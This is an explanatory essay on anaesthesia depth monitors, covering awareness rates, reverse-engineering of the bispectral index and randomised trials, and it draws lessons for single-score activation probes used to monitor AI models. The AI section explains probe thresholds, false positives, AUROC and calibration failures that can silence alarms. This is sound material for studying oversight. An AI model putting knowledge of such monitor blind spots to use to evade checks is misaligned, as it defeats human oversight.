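# What anaesthesia depth monitors teach about single-score runtime monitoring of AI systems

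## General anaesthesia, awareness, and monitors that report one number

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a patient is unconscious, forms no memory of the operation and does not move while the surgeon works. Depth-of-anaesthesia monitors estimate how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. Electrodes on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG), and software reduces the recording to an index, a single number usually between 0 and 100. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) monitor their systems similarly, reducing a model's internal workings to one score and raising an alarm when the score passes a set level. Anaesthetists have had such indices since the 1990s, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials and volunteer experiments.

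The monitors address awareness during general anaesthesia, which staff in the operating theatre may not notice. In the early 2000s, a 46-year-old woman in a trial of high-risk patients heard the staff talking about the war in Afghanistan during her lung transplant. She disagreed with what they said but could not speak or move. She told interviewers about it a few hours later, the next day and again after a month.

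She could not move because anaesthetists use separate drugs for the separate parts of the anaesthetic state. A hypnotic, either a gas such as sevoflurane or an intravenous drug such as propofol, takes away consciousness and memory. Opioids blunt the body's response to pain. Muscle relaxants (neuromuscular blocking drugs) stop nerves from activating muscles, which makes it easier to pass a breathing tube and keeps the surgical field still. Relaxants have no hypnotic effect. A patient who has too little hypnotic and no relaxant will often move, and *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists such movement as the most common and intuitive sign of trouble. A full dose of relaxant removes this sign because the patient cannot move.

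### Awareness and how researchers count it

Anaesthetists use "awareness" for being conscious during general anaesthesia and remembering it afterwards. Being conscious without later remembering it is usually called wakefulness. The *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project* (NAP5), by British and Irish anaesthetists, adopts a six-grade scale that distinguishes the two. Three of its grades describe patients who were conscious during surgery but cannot recall it, and in one of those three the patient still has nightmares or post-traumatic stress later. Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026) make the same distinction in *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*. They say that the depth of the anaesthetic determines whether an experience occurs, while storing a memory of it is a separate process that can fail on its own. Every published rate of awareness therefore excludes patients who were conscious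 but do not remember it.

The usual way to find those memories is a short interview that Brice, Hetherington and Utting introduced in 1970. The interviewer asks what the patient last remembers before going to sleep, what they first remember on waking, whether they remember anything in between, whether they dreamed, and what the worst thing about the operation was. The interviewer doesn't ask directly whether the patient was awake.

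Sebel, Bowdle and colleagues (2004), in *The Incidence of Awareness During Anesthesia*, put these questions to patients at seven American academic hospitals, first in the recovery room and again at least a week later. Of 19,575 patients, 25 (0.13%) had been aware. Twelve of the 25 remembered being unable to move or breathe, twelve remembered sounds or voices, and seven remembered pain. The investigators could class another 46 patients' accounts only as possible awareness. Sebel and colleagues applied the 0.13% rate to some 20 million anaesthetics a year and estimated 26,000 cases annually in the United States.

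The maker of the best-known depth monitor funded that study, supplied its statistical processing and employed Sebel as a consultant, and it stood to gain commercially from a large number of cases. The rate does not depend on the company's evidence, though. A Swedish study of 11,785 patients had already found 0.16%, and one to two cases per thousand remains the standard figure for interview studies of routine surgery.

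Awareness is much more likely in some operations, often because the patient is too ill to tolerate a full dose of anaesthetic. Guo and colleagues put the incidence at 0.4% to 1.5% for cardiac surgery and roughly 0.2% to 1% for caesarean delivery under general anaesthesia. They cite estimates of 11% to 43% for emergency trauma surgery, but warn that methods and populations differ widely between studies. The rate of post-traumatic stress disorder after awareness is also less certain than older papers suggest. Early studies put it at 30% to 70% but did not always separate symptoms from a diagnosis, and more recent cohorts report much lower rates.

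Rates also change with the way researchers ask. NAP5 did not question patients at all. For a year from June 2012, coordinators in every public hospital in the UK and Ireland passed on any new report of awareness that reached the health service, nearly all of them volunteered by the patient. The resulting estimate was one case in about 19,600 anaesthetics. It rose to one in 8,200 when patients had received a muscle relaxant and fell to one in about 135,900 when they had not. (Relaxants tend to go with bigger operations, so the drug's concealing effect may not account for the whole of that gap.)

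Walker, Bell and colleagues, in *Patient reported outcome of adult perioperative anaesthesia in the United Kingdom*, used a Brice-type questionnaire in the same country over two days in May 2014 and found one case in 800, more than twenty times the NAP5 rate. Mashour, Kent and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall*, applied two methods to one cohort, so different populations cannot explain the difference in their results. A Brice interview about a month after surgery found 19 cases among 18,847 patients, or 0.1%, whereas routine quality-assurance data from the day after surgery gave 0.02%. Because the timing and the questions both differed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

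The timing of the questions probably has its own effect. In Sebel's study, 14 of the 25 cases were found only at the second interview, and NAP5 cites an American quality programme that asked Brice questions twice within 48 hours and found only one case in 14,500. But *Detection method of intraoperative awareness*, a randomised comparison in 2,112 patients, found no significant effect of when the Brice questions were asked. Its counts were very small, though. Among the men, it found three cases with Brice questions and none with a quality-control form.

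Asking more questions also produces more false reports. The questionnaire that Walker and colleagues used flagged 338 of 12,674 patients who had received a general anaesthetic. After reviewing each one, the investigators kept 15, 14 as "possible" cases and one as "probable". Some patients had evidently understood the word "awareness" differently from the researchers. Counting only the probable case would give a British interview rate of one in 12,674, not far from the rate NAP5 obtained by waiting for complaints. NAP5 also objects that researchers using the Brice interview seldom report how they turn answers into confirmed cases, and it does not accept the interview as a gold standard. It acknowledges that its own network may have missed patients whose reports never reached an anaesthetist.

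This uncertainty carries over to any monitor of awareness. Unlike a thermometer, which can be checked against a better thermometer, an awareness monitor has to be checked against what patients remember and choose to report, and a panel's judgement of whether to believe them.

### What anaesthetists watched before the indices

Before processed EEG, anaesthetists judged the depth of anaesthesia from movement, tears, sweating, eyelid and pupil reflexes, and rises in pulse and blood pressure. Chen and colleagues note that these signs can also appear in an unconscious patient. Awareness can also occur without them, and Sebel and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients who reported it generally did not have a fast pulse or high blood pressure. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, make the pulse even less informative, as does the unstable circulation of a very sick patient.

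During gas anaesthesia, a sensor in the breathing circuit also measures the anaesthetic in the patient's exhaled breath. The value at the end of each breath, the end-tidal anaesthetic concentration (ETAC), approximates the concentration in the blood and, after a few minutes, in the brain. Gases differ in potency, so anaesthetists express ETAC in multiples of the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. 1 MAC is about 1.8% of the gas in the lungs for sevoflurane and about 1.15% for isoflurane, which is more potent. Older patients need less anaesthetic, so anaesthetists adjust MAC for age. A common minimum is 0.7 age-adjusted MAC, or roughly 1.3% sevoflurane in a middle-aged adult. Guo and colleagues associate this level with a low probability of recall but caution that the figure comes from trials in high-risk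 patients and has not been established as a universal target.

ETAC measures the drug, so clinicians have to infer the brain's response. MAC is defined by movement, which depends largely on the spinal cord. It is also a population median, so a patient who is unusually resistant to the gas may be conscious at a concentration that is ample for most people. Monitoring ETAC, pulse and blood pressure in the ordinary way did not prevent the 25 American cases, although a list of failures cannot show how many other cases it did prevent.

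With intravenous anaesthesia the anaesthetist loses this check, because there is no comparable routine reading for propofol. If a pump is wrongly set, or a cannula slips out of the vein under the surgical drapes, the drug stops reaching the patient and the anaesthetist can't detect this from the patient's breath. According to *ETHER*, a proposal for a European registry of surgical data, it is still uncertain whether intravenous anaesthesia leads to more awareness, and a 13,000-patient trial called THRIVE is under way to find out.

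### The bispectral index and its rivals

An index computed from the EEG was meant to measure the anaesthetic's effect on the brain. The most studied is the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 100 (awake) to 0 (no detectable brain activity), with a usual target of 40 to 60 during surgery. A reading above 60 suggests that the patient may be too lightly anaesthetised, and one well below 40 suggests that they are receiving more drug than the operation needs. The software combines several features of the EEG using a formula that the manufacturer has not disclosed.

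That manufacturer was Aspect Medical Systems, of Massachusetts. Brown's trade-press article, *EEG monitor uses bi-spectral analysis to optimize anesthesia*, traces the company to Nassib Chamoun, who became interested in medical uses of bispectral analysis as a biomedical engineering student at Boston University. The technique examines how waves of different frequencies relate to one another. Chamoun founded the firm in 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the index for marketing in October 1996 as a measure of the effects of anaesthetics and sedatives on the brain. In 2003 it cleared a further claim, that guiding anaesthesia with BIS may be associated with less awareness in adults. By the end of that year, about 19,500 BIS monitors and modules were installed worldwide. Covidien bought Aspect for $210 million in 2009, and Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, still sells the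 monitor.

Competitors followed with their own formulas. GE Healthcare's Entropy module measures how irregular the EEG is. Narcotrend, a German device, sorts the EEG into lettered stages from A (awake) to F and also displays an index from 100 down to 0. Masimo's SedLine reports a Patient State Index, also from 0 to 100, but its recommended range for surgery is 25 to 50. A reading of 55 is therefore too high on SedLine but on target on another manufacturer's monitor.

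### The same idea applied to an AI model

A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before it produces each piece of its reply. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Whoever runs the model can record them, much as whoever attaches the electrodes can record an EEG, and they are about as hard to read by eye.

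An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations and outputs a score. To build one, developers collect two kinds of examples, such as conversations in which a user seeks help with a weapon and conversations in which nobody does. They record the model's activations on each example and fit a formula that gives the first kind high scores and the second kind low ones. The formula can be as simple as a weighted sum. They also choose an alarm threshold. When a new conversation scores above it, the system might block the reply or pass the conversation to a slower and more careful check.

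Four terms describe how well such a monitor works, whether it is used on a patient or an AI model. Suppose a probe scores nine conversations, with an alarm threshold of 0.5. The four harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that raise an alarm. Three of the four harmful conversations score above 0.5, so it is 75%.
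- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, in this instance one in five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch every harmful conversation and double the false-positive rate to 40%.
- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. There are 20 ways to pair a harmful conversation with a harmless one, and the harmful one scores higher in 17 of them, which makes the AUROC 0.85. No threshold enters into it. A value of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is perfect separation.
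- **Calibration**, as the word is used in what follows, is whether a given score means the same thing in every group, setting or version. If the same nine conversations took place in another language and every score came out at half its former value, their order would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.85. But no score would reach 0.5, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

The false-positive rate matters more when harmful conversations are rare. If they were as rare as awareness was in the classic interview studies, 10,000 conversations would include about ten harmful ones. At the rates above, the probe would catch seven or eight of those and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms.

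An anaesthetist who reads 45 on a BIS monitor and an engineer who sees a probe's score stay below its threshold are both worried about something they cannot observe directly. Each relies on a number that tracked it in the cases its designers studied. How much the engineer can learn from the anaesthetist's experience depends on whether the two numbers go wrong for the same reasons and whether the people who rely on them respond in the same way.

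## How the bispectral index is calculated

The brain signal that reaches the forehead is about 10 to 20 millionths of a volt in an awake adult. *Counting the waves* (Schuller and Ly, 2025) describes how a depth monitor turns this signal into an index. An amplifier magnifies the voltage difference between two electrodes and cancels whatever both pick up, which removes much of the electrical noise of an operating theatre. The monitor then measures the signal about 256 times a second and cuts it into overlapping segments, or epochs, each about two seconds long.

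Software discards epochs that contain obvious artefact, meaning signals from something other than the brain, such as a blink or the current of an electric surgical knife. Artefact that resembles EEG gets through. Schuller and Ly cite a transformer in an operating table and the flutter of a warm-air blower, both of which have altered index values.

The software calculates a Fourier transform of each remaining epoch, which expresses the waveform as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. The power at each frequency is proportional to the square of that wave's height. Drugs such as propofol and sevoflurane raise the power below about 30 Hz (cycles per second) and lower it above that. The software adds up the power within chosen frequency bands and calculates ratios between the totals.

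Much of the power above 30 Hz comes from muscle, which produces more than 90% of it in an awake person. The forehead muscles lie directly under the electrodes, and their electrical activity (EMG) extends from below 1 Hz to over 200 Hz, covering the whole range of the EEG. Muscle tone falls as anaesthesia deepens, even without a muscle relaxant, so a high-frequency ratio can follow the drug's effect quite well while measuring mostly muscle activity.

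### What the maker disclosed and what it kept secret

Most of what outsiders knew about Aspect's undisclosed formula came from Rampil's 1998 primer on EEG processing. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* (Musizza and Ribaric, 2010) still relied on it. In this account, the index combines four quantities.

Two of them detect burst suppression, a pattern of very deep anaesthesia in which flat stretches of EEG alternate with bursts of large waves. The burst suppression ratio is the percentage of the last minute or so during which the EEG was flat, so 15 flat seconds in 60 give a ratio of 25%. The QUAZI suppression index is meant for recordings in which electrical interference would hide the flat stretches.

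The relative beta ratio compares fast activity with slower activity:

beta ratio = log₁₀ (power at 30–47 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz)

One component of the index is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of EEG power in a faster frequency band to power in a slower one. It is 0 when the two bands have equal power and −1 when the faster band has a tenth of the power of the slower one. It falls as a patient loses consciousness, because power drops in the faster band and rises in the slower one.

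SyncFastSlow gave the index its name. It uses bispectral analysis, which tests whether the timing of waves at different frequencies is linked. Suppose an EEG contains waves at 3 Hz and 10 Hz. If the processes behind them interact, they can produce a third wave at 13 Hz whose timing depends on theirs. If three unrelated processes produce waves at those frequencies, their relative timing drifts. An ordinary power spectrum looks the same in both cases, but the bispectrum is large only in the first. SyncFastSlow is the logarithm of the ratio of the bispectrum summed from 0.5 to 47 Hz to the bispectrum summed from 40 to 47 Hz.

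The weights given to these quantities reportedly changed with the depth of anaesthesia, with the beta ratio counting most in light sedation, SyncFastSlow at surgical levels and burst suppression in the deepest anaesthesia. The maker withheld the weights, the rule for moving from one set to the next, and the exact calculation of QUAZI. An anaesthetist who knew what went into the index therefore still could not work out why a particular patient's reading was 58.

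### A reconstruction from 31 million readings

Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, tried to recover the missing rules from the monitor's output. They took second-by-second recordings from 5,427 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, all made with version 4.1 of the software, which dates from 2004. (The original 1992 version predicted whether a patient would move when the surgeon cut the skin.) They removed readings with a poor signal, which left 31.4 million, then fitted a model on 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 1,085.

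Lee and colleagues began by counting how often each index value occurred. With so many readings, the counts should form a fairly smooth curve, but they changed abruptly at 41, 61 and 78, and far too many readings were 41 or 61. They interpreted these breaks as points where the software changes equations. They added a boundary at 21 from earlier research, dividing the scale into five ranges.

The pile-ups may come from how the software handles a result that falls outside the range its equation was meant for. Reporting the boundary value in those cases would make readings accumulate there. Lee and colleagues say that a design of this kind needs a rule for such results, but they did not establish what the rule is. If this explanation is right, a reading can stay at 61 for a while as the EEG changes.

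To estimate the index, Lee and colleagues first used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to assign each reading to a range. They then fitted a separate linear equation for each range. The inputs were the burst suppression ratio (B, in per cent), the beta ratio (R), the EMG power between 70 and 110 Hz (E, in decibels) and the spectral edge frequency (S, in Hz), below which 95% of the EEG's power lies.

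| Range | When the equation applies | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|
| 0–21 | B above 49.8 | 42.1 − 0.42B + 0.01R |
| 21–41 | E below 34.2 and S below 20.2, with B above 2.1 or S below 14.8 | 29.9 − 0.42B + 0.91S + 3.06R + 0.04E |
| 41–61 | E below 34.2 and S below 20.2, with B no higher than 2.1 and S at least 14.8 | −57.6 − 3.01B + 3.84S − 8.70R + 0.96E |
| 61–78 | E or S at or above its limit, with R below −0.7 | 5.3 − 1.43B + 2.55S + 4.26R + 0.41E |
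| 78–98 | E or S at or above its limit, with R at least −0.7 | 65.2 − 1.97B + 0.88S + 7.89R − 0.07E |

The median absolute error was 4.1, so half of the estimates fell within about four points of the monitor's own reading. The tree was weakest at the boundary of 41, where it chose the correct side 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the absence of QUAZI, which they could not calculate because nobody outside the company knew the method. They also expect the model to do worse while patients are falling asleep or waking, when the index changes quickly.

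The researchers calculated SyncFastSlow, but it is missing from the table. Spectral edge and EMG together separated the ranges better than SyncFastSlow did. The researchers questioned whether the monitor used SyncFastSlow at all, because bispectral analysis needs a lot of computing power and the monitor does not export the result.

The equations estimate the value the monitor displays, not whether the patient is conscious. The Korean records contained no information about consciousness, so the error of four points does not measure how well BIS detects it.

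### A worked example

Consider a patient with no burst suppression, a spectral edge of 18 Hz, a beta ratio of −1.0 and EMG power of 28 dB. These values lead to the equation for 41–61:

−57.6 + (3.84 × 18) − (8.70 × −1.0) + (0.96 × 28) = 47.1

The reading is well inside the usual target of 40 to 60. Now let the forehead muscles tense, so that EMG power rises to 36 dB, and keep everything else the same. EMG has passed the limit of 34.2 dB, and the equation for 61–78 takes over:

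5.3 + (2.55 × 18) + (4.26 × −1.0) + (0.41 × 36) = 61.7

The index has risen from 47 to 62, above the target range, although the brain's activity has not changed. Nearly half of the rise comes from the switch to a different equation. The original would have given 54.8.

Real muscle activity would probably add more, because it also raises power between 30 and 47 Hz and with it the beta ratio. If power in that band rose from a tenth to a quarter of the power at 11–20 Hz, the beta ratio would be about −0.6. The equation for scores of 78–98 would then apply and give 74, which is below its own range, so this is one of the cases that need a boundary rule.

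A change in the EEG alone can have much the same effect. If EMG stays at its original 28 dB and the spectral edge rises from 18 to 20.5 Hz, as might happen when the anaesthetic is wearing off, the estimate is 65. Given the model's typical error, an anaesthetist could not distinguish this patient from the one with tense muscles from the index alone.

The sudden switch at 34.2 dB belongs to the statistical model, however, and the monitor's software may contain nothing like it.

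### What the software turned out to contain

*Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia* (Connor, 2022) is based on more direct evidence. Connor had earlier taken apart a BIS monitor, the A-2000, extracted its program as machine code and built an emulator that could run it on any EEG. For the 2022 paper, Connor ran EEG recordings from 12 surgical patients through the program, tracked which parts were active, and rewrote those parts in a readable programming language.

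The faithful copy, ibis, gave almost the same output as the monitor, with a correlation of 0.997 and a mean difference of a quarter of a point (spread 2.6). Connor also wrote a simplified version, openibis, in 64 lines of code. Its correlation was 0.94 and its mean difference 2.6 points (spread 12), so it is better for explaining the index than for reproducing individual readings.

The monitor runs the same program on every patient's EEG, so having only twelve patients is less of a weakness here than in a validation study, which would need far more. The main risk is that their recordings never triggered some rarely used part of the program. Later software may also differ from the A-2000's.

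Connor found that the bispectral index (BIS) does not appear to depend on bispectral analysis at all. Bispectral analysis needs the phase of each wave, meaning its timing relative to the others, but Schuller and Ly report that the BIS program discards this information as soon as it has calculated the Fourier transform. Musizza and Ribaric, like other reviewers, had described bispectral analysis as the main component of BIS, so the published account was wrong on this point for more than twenty years.

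Schuller and Ly summarise the calculation that Connor uncovered. Apart from burst suppression, it rests mainly on three ratios of ordinary power:

- The beta ratio is the one that Rampil had described.
- Normalised gamma compares power at 40–47 Hz with total power from 0.5 to 47 Hz. These are the frequency limits given for SyncFastSlow, applied to power instead of the bispectrum.
- The delta ratio compares slow waves, at 0.5–4 Hz, with power at 11–20 Hz.

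The program stretches and compresses the beta ratio and normalised gamma so that both fit roughly on the BIS scale. If the beta ratio then has the lower value, the program uses it. If normalised gamma is lower, the program blends the two and gives gamma more weight when slow waves are strong. Burst suppression of 10% to 50% pulls the result down to between 20 and 40. Above 50% the program ignores the other ratios and uses a single line:

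BIS = 50 − (suppression ratio ÷ 2)

An EEG that is flat 80% of the time therefore gives an index of 10. Lee's equation gives 8.5, so the two reconstructions nearly agree at this end of the scale.

The complete program has over ten ratios and several rules that depend on the recent past. Some of these rules use features from the previous four minutes to choose between ratios, and EEG from up to 20 minutes earlier can change the threshold for detecting suppression. Two patients with the same EEG at a given moment can therefore have different readings.

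The developers chose the combination that best fitted the drugs and patients in their own data, and did not derive it from a theory of consciousness. Schuller and Ly call BIS a "group-level 'best fit'" and contrast it with a pulse oximeter, whose reading has a defined physical meaning. They also note that the studies used to set depth scales between waking and loss of consciousness generally avoided muscle relaxants, which many surgical patients receive.

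Connor's work also changes how to read the EMG example. The blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* points out that the reverse-engineered program does not seem to use EMG deliberately, and that muscle activity gets in because it shares frequencies with the EEG. The EMG variable in Lee's model is therefore probably a stand-in, because muscles that are active at 70–110 Hz are also active at 30–47 Hz, where the program does its calculation. The jump from 47 to 62 is in the right direction, but its exact size should not be taken literally. Lersch, Zingg and colleagues (2023), in the German review *Das prozessierte EEG zur personalisierten Dosierung von Anästhetika während Allgemeinanästhesie*, say that the reliance on 40–47 Hz explains why BIS rises so markedly with muscle activity. It also explains why the index falls after a dose of muscle relaxant, even in fully awake volunteers.

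### Smoothing and delay

A ratio calculated from two seconds of EEG varies too much to be useful, so monitors average over a longer period. In the Korean recordings, the default for the power spectrum was 30 seconds. The suppression ratio in Connor's program covers 63 seconds and the separate EMG display only about 10, so the quantities on the screen describe slightly different periods.

Smoothing delays the displayed index. Suppose a patient's unsmoothed index jumps from 45 to 75 and stays there. With a simple average over the last 30 seconds, the display rises by one point a second, passing 60 after 15 seconds and reaching 75 after 30. Averaging over 60 seconds doubles both times. A longer average would suppress more false alarms from brief disturbances, but it would also delay true alarms.

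Musizza and Ribaric note that every commercial depth index has some delay of this kind. The delay may matter little during steady anaesthesia, but it matters more when a patient is waking, because the patient may already be conscious by the time the index passes 60.

### One number with several causes

A rise in BIS from 47 to 62 may mean that the patient needs more anaesthetic, that the patient's forehead muscles have tensed, or that a warm-air blower is affecting the cables. Some drugs, such as ketamine, can also raise the index while the patient remains unconscious. These causes require different responses, but the anaesthetist cannot tell them apart from the index alone.

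Muscle activity is particularly hard to interpret because it tends to return when anaesthesia becomes too light. A rise in EMG may be contaminating the index, or it may be an early sign that the patient is waking. Lee and colleagues suggest that when muscle activity has recovered and the index is high, a spectral edge below 20.2 Hz with EMG above 34.2 dB can help rule out awareness. Using the thresholds this way is risky because they derived them by predicting the monitor's output in patients whose consciousness nobody had tested.

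Besides the index, BIS monitors display the raw EEG, the suppression ratio, a bar for EMG and a signal quality index. Recent models add a coloured chart of power at each frequency over time. Schuller and Ly advise anaesthetists to check the raw waveform before they trust a number. The signal quality index reflects electrode contact and the share of epochs with artefact, so it can be high even when the BIS is misleading.

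GE's Entropy monitor builds one of these checks into its main display. Its developers published the algorithm in 2004. It calculates spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly power is spread across frequencies. With the power divided into shares p₁ to pₙ, one for each of n frequencies, the formula is:

spectral entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) ÷ log n

The result is 1 if every frequency has an equal share and 0 if a single frequency has all the power. Four frequencies with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.68. A recording from an awake patient mixes brain and muscle activity, so it has a flatter spectrum, and therefore higher entropy, than one from an anaesthetised patient, which is dominated by slow waves.

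The monitor displays two entropy scores. State Entropy covers 0.8 to 32 Hz and runs from 0 to 91, while Response Entropy covers 0.8 to 47 Hz and runs from 0 to 100. The developers expected muscle activity to affect mainly Response Entropy, so a gap between the two scores would reveal it. But Schuller and Ly report that muscle activity affects both scores, because muscle also produces power below 32 Hz.

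## Randomised trials of anaesthesia guided by the index

An index with these faults could still be useful if anaesthetists prevent more awareness when they can see it. Five large randomised trials, published between 2004 and 2012, tested this by assigning patients to anaesthesia guided by BIS or by something else, then asking them what they remembered. Two found a large benefit and three found none. The results differ mostly because the trials compared BIS with different alternatives.

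### B-Aware: the index against routine care

*Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia* (Myles, Leslie and colleagues, 2004) reported the first of the five trials, B-Aware. The trial recruited adults between 2000 and 2002, mostly in Australian hospitals. All were due to receive a muscle relaxant and had at least one risk factor for awareness, such as high-risk heart surgery or a previous episode of awareness. The investigators chose these patients because they expected about 1% of them to be aware under routine care, several times the rate in ordinary surgery. They hoped that using the index would cut this rate to 0.1%.

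In the BIS group, the anaesthetist adjusted the drugs to keep the index between 40 and 60 until the surgeon closed the wound. The protocol set no alarm limits, and in most cases the alarm stayed off, which was the monitor's default. Anaesthetists had to record the index every five minutes for the first hour and every ten minutes after that. Patients in the routine-care group wore the same forehead sensor, but nobody switched the monitor on.

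Interviewers asked patients about their memories a few hours after surgery, the next day and after 30 days. Three experienced anaesthetists then judged each report. Neither the interviewers nor the anaesthetists knew which group a patient was in. The anaesthetists confirmed awareness in 2 of 1,225 patients in the BIS group and 11 of 1,238 in the routine-care group. That is a reduction of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 17% to 98%. On these figures, anaesthetists would have to use the index in 138 high-risk patients to prevent one case. At the Australian price of US$16 an operation, each case prevented would cost about $2,200.

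The result depends on only thirteen events. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the index had no effect, was 0.022. One more aware patient in the BIS group would have raised it to about 0.057, above the conventional limit of 0.05. Thirty patients in that group were never interviewed, mainly because they were critically ill or had died. When Myles and colleagues excluded patients who remembered events but not the pain of surgery, the count became 2 against 9 and the p-value rose to 0.065.

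The committee classed another 36 reports as possible awareness, 20 in the BIS group and 16 in the routine-care group. With the confirmed cases added, the totals are 22 and 27, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.49). Most of the possible cases were vivid dreams about something other than the operation, and some of the remembered sounds and sensations may have come from intensive care. If few of these 36 patients had really been aware, including them would hide a true effect. But the size of the benefit depends on how the committee's three members separated confirmed from possible cases.

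On average, patients in the BIS group did not receive more anaesthetic. Among patients who received gas, the median concentration was 0.57 MAC with the index and 0.61 MAC without it, and anaesthetists who gave propofol by a target-controlled pump set slightly lower targets when they had the index. So if the index prevented awareness, it probably did so by showing the anaesthetist when a particular patient needed more.

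Aspect, the monitor's maker, lent equipment and gave the trial some unrestricted funding. It had also paid travel expenses for Leslie, one of the lead investigators. Grants from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists and hospital research funds also supported the trial. The investigators reported that sponsors had no role in its design, analysis or writing.

### Three trials against an alarm on gas concentration

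Anaesthetists at Washington University in St Louis thought that B-Aware had compared the index with too weak an alternative. One of them, Alex Evers, said in *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness* (Washington University, 2008) that it was "like having a control group that got no treatment". Most operating theatres that use anaesthetic gas already measure ETAC, and Evers and his colleagues wanted to know whether the index was better than proper use of that reading.

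Their first trial, B-Unaware, randomised 2,000 high-risk patients at a single hospital (Avidan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008, *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index*). Anaesthetists aimed for a BIS of 40 to 60 in one group and an ETAC of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC in the other. An audible alarm marked the lower ETAC limit. A BIS monitor also ran in the second group, but the anaesthetist could not see it.

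Two of the 967 patients in the index group were definitely aware, as were two of the 974 in the gas protocol group. The difference was zero, but its confidence interval ran from 0.56 percentage points in favour of the index to 0.57 against it. The overall rate was only 0.2%, so this result does not rule out a large benefit or a large harm from the index.

A second trial, BAG-RECALL, was three times the size of the first and was designed to estimate the effect more precisely in the same kind of patient, again during gas anaesthesia (Avidan, Palanca and colleagues, 2009, *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial*). The investigators randomised 6,041 patients in St Louis, Chicago and Winnipeg. An alert sounded in the BIS group when the index fell below 40 or rose above 60, and in the ETAC group when the concentration left the range of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC. Staff in both groups also received training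 and checklists.

Definite awareness occurred in 7 of 2,861 patients in the BIS group and 2 of 2,852 in the ETAC group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 percentage points in favour of the index to 0.38 against it, which is consistent with the index preventing at most about three more cases per 10,000 high-risk patients than the gas alarm. Washington University's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness* (2011) reports 19 definite or possible cases in the BIS group and 8 in the ETAC group. That difference is on the edge of statistical significance. Evers thought that both protocols had probably reduced awareness, but objected that the index had proved no better than a simpler and less expensive method.

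Both trials had selected high-risk patients. The Michigan Awareness Control Study enrolled surgical patients without selecting for risk, at three hospitals of one academic centre, and tested automatic alerts instead of a target range. In Mashour, Tremper and Avidan's *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness Control Study"*, the anaesthetist received an electronic alert when BIS rose above 60 in one group, and when the anaesthetic concentration fell below 0.5 MAC in the other. The calculation of anaesthetic concentration also included intravenous drugs.

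Mashour, Shanks and colleagues (2012), in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall in an unselected surgical population*, reported definite awareness in 8 of 9,460 patients in the BIS group and 11 of 9,376 in the concentration group (p = 0.48). They stopped the trial for futility at an interim analysis, because more patients were unlikely to change the result. The difference is about one case per 3,000 patients. If it were real, a trial would need roughly 150,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

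Mashour and colleagues also made an unplanned comparison between patients under the BIS protocol and patients in the study who had received no alerts of either kind. Definite or possible awareness was 4.7 times less common under the protocol (confidence interval 1.7 to 13.1). The result agrees with B-Aware, but it is weaker evidence than the trial's main comparison because nobody had been randomised to go without alerts, and the patients who did may have differed in other ways.

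### Intravenous anaesthesia in China

The fifth trial enrolled only patients receiving intravenous anaesthesia, for which an ETAC alarm is impossible. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Bispectral index monitoring prevent awareness during total intravenous anesthesia*, studied 5,228 adults. An earlier estimate had put the rate of awareness during this kind of anaesthesia in China at 1%. The protocol recommended keeping the BIS between 40 and 60 in one group. In the other, the monitor recorded the index with its screen covered, and the anaesthetist relied on clinical signs.

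Four of 2,919 patients in the BIS group were aware (0.14%), against 15 of 2,309 in the control group (0.65%). The odds of awareness were 79% lower with the index (confidence interval 37% to 93%). Unlike the B-Aware result, this difference remains statistically significant when possible cases are included, which makes the count 8 against 21.

Medtronic, the monitor's present owner, says in its marketing guide *Monitoring Intraoperative Depth of Anesthesia with the Bispectral Index (BIS) Monitor* that the 13 hospitals allocated patients in a 1:1 ratio, but the groups differ by 610 patients. Tossing a coin for each of the 5,228 patients would usually produce groups within about 140 of each other. Either the allocation was not 1:1, or many more control patients dropped out before the analysis, or staff did not always follow the allocation. The last two could have made the groups differ in their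 risk of awareness from the start.

### What the index was compared with

| Trial | Index group | Comparison group | Aware with index | Aware in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware, 2004 | Target 40–60, alarm usually off | Routine care | 2 of 1,225 (0.16%) | 11 of 1,238 (0.89%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2011 | Target 40–60 | Routine care | 4 of 2,919 (0.14%) | 15 of 2,309 (0.65%) |
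| B-Unaware, 2008 | Target 40–60 | Target 0.7–1.3 MAC, with alarm | 2 of 967 (0.21%) | 2 of 974 (0.21%) |
| BAG-RECALL, 2011 | Alert below 40 or above 60 | Alert below 0.7 or above 1.3 MAC | 7 of 2,861 (0.24%) | 2 of 2,852 (0.07%) |
| Michigan, 2012 | Alert above 60 | Alert below 0.5 MAC | 8 of 9,460 (0.08%) | 11 of 9,376 (0.12%) |

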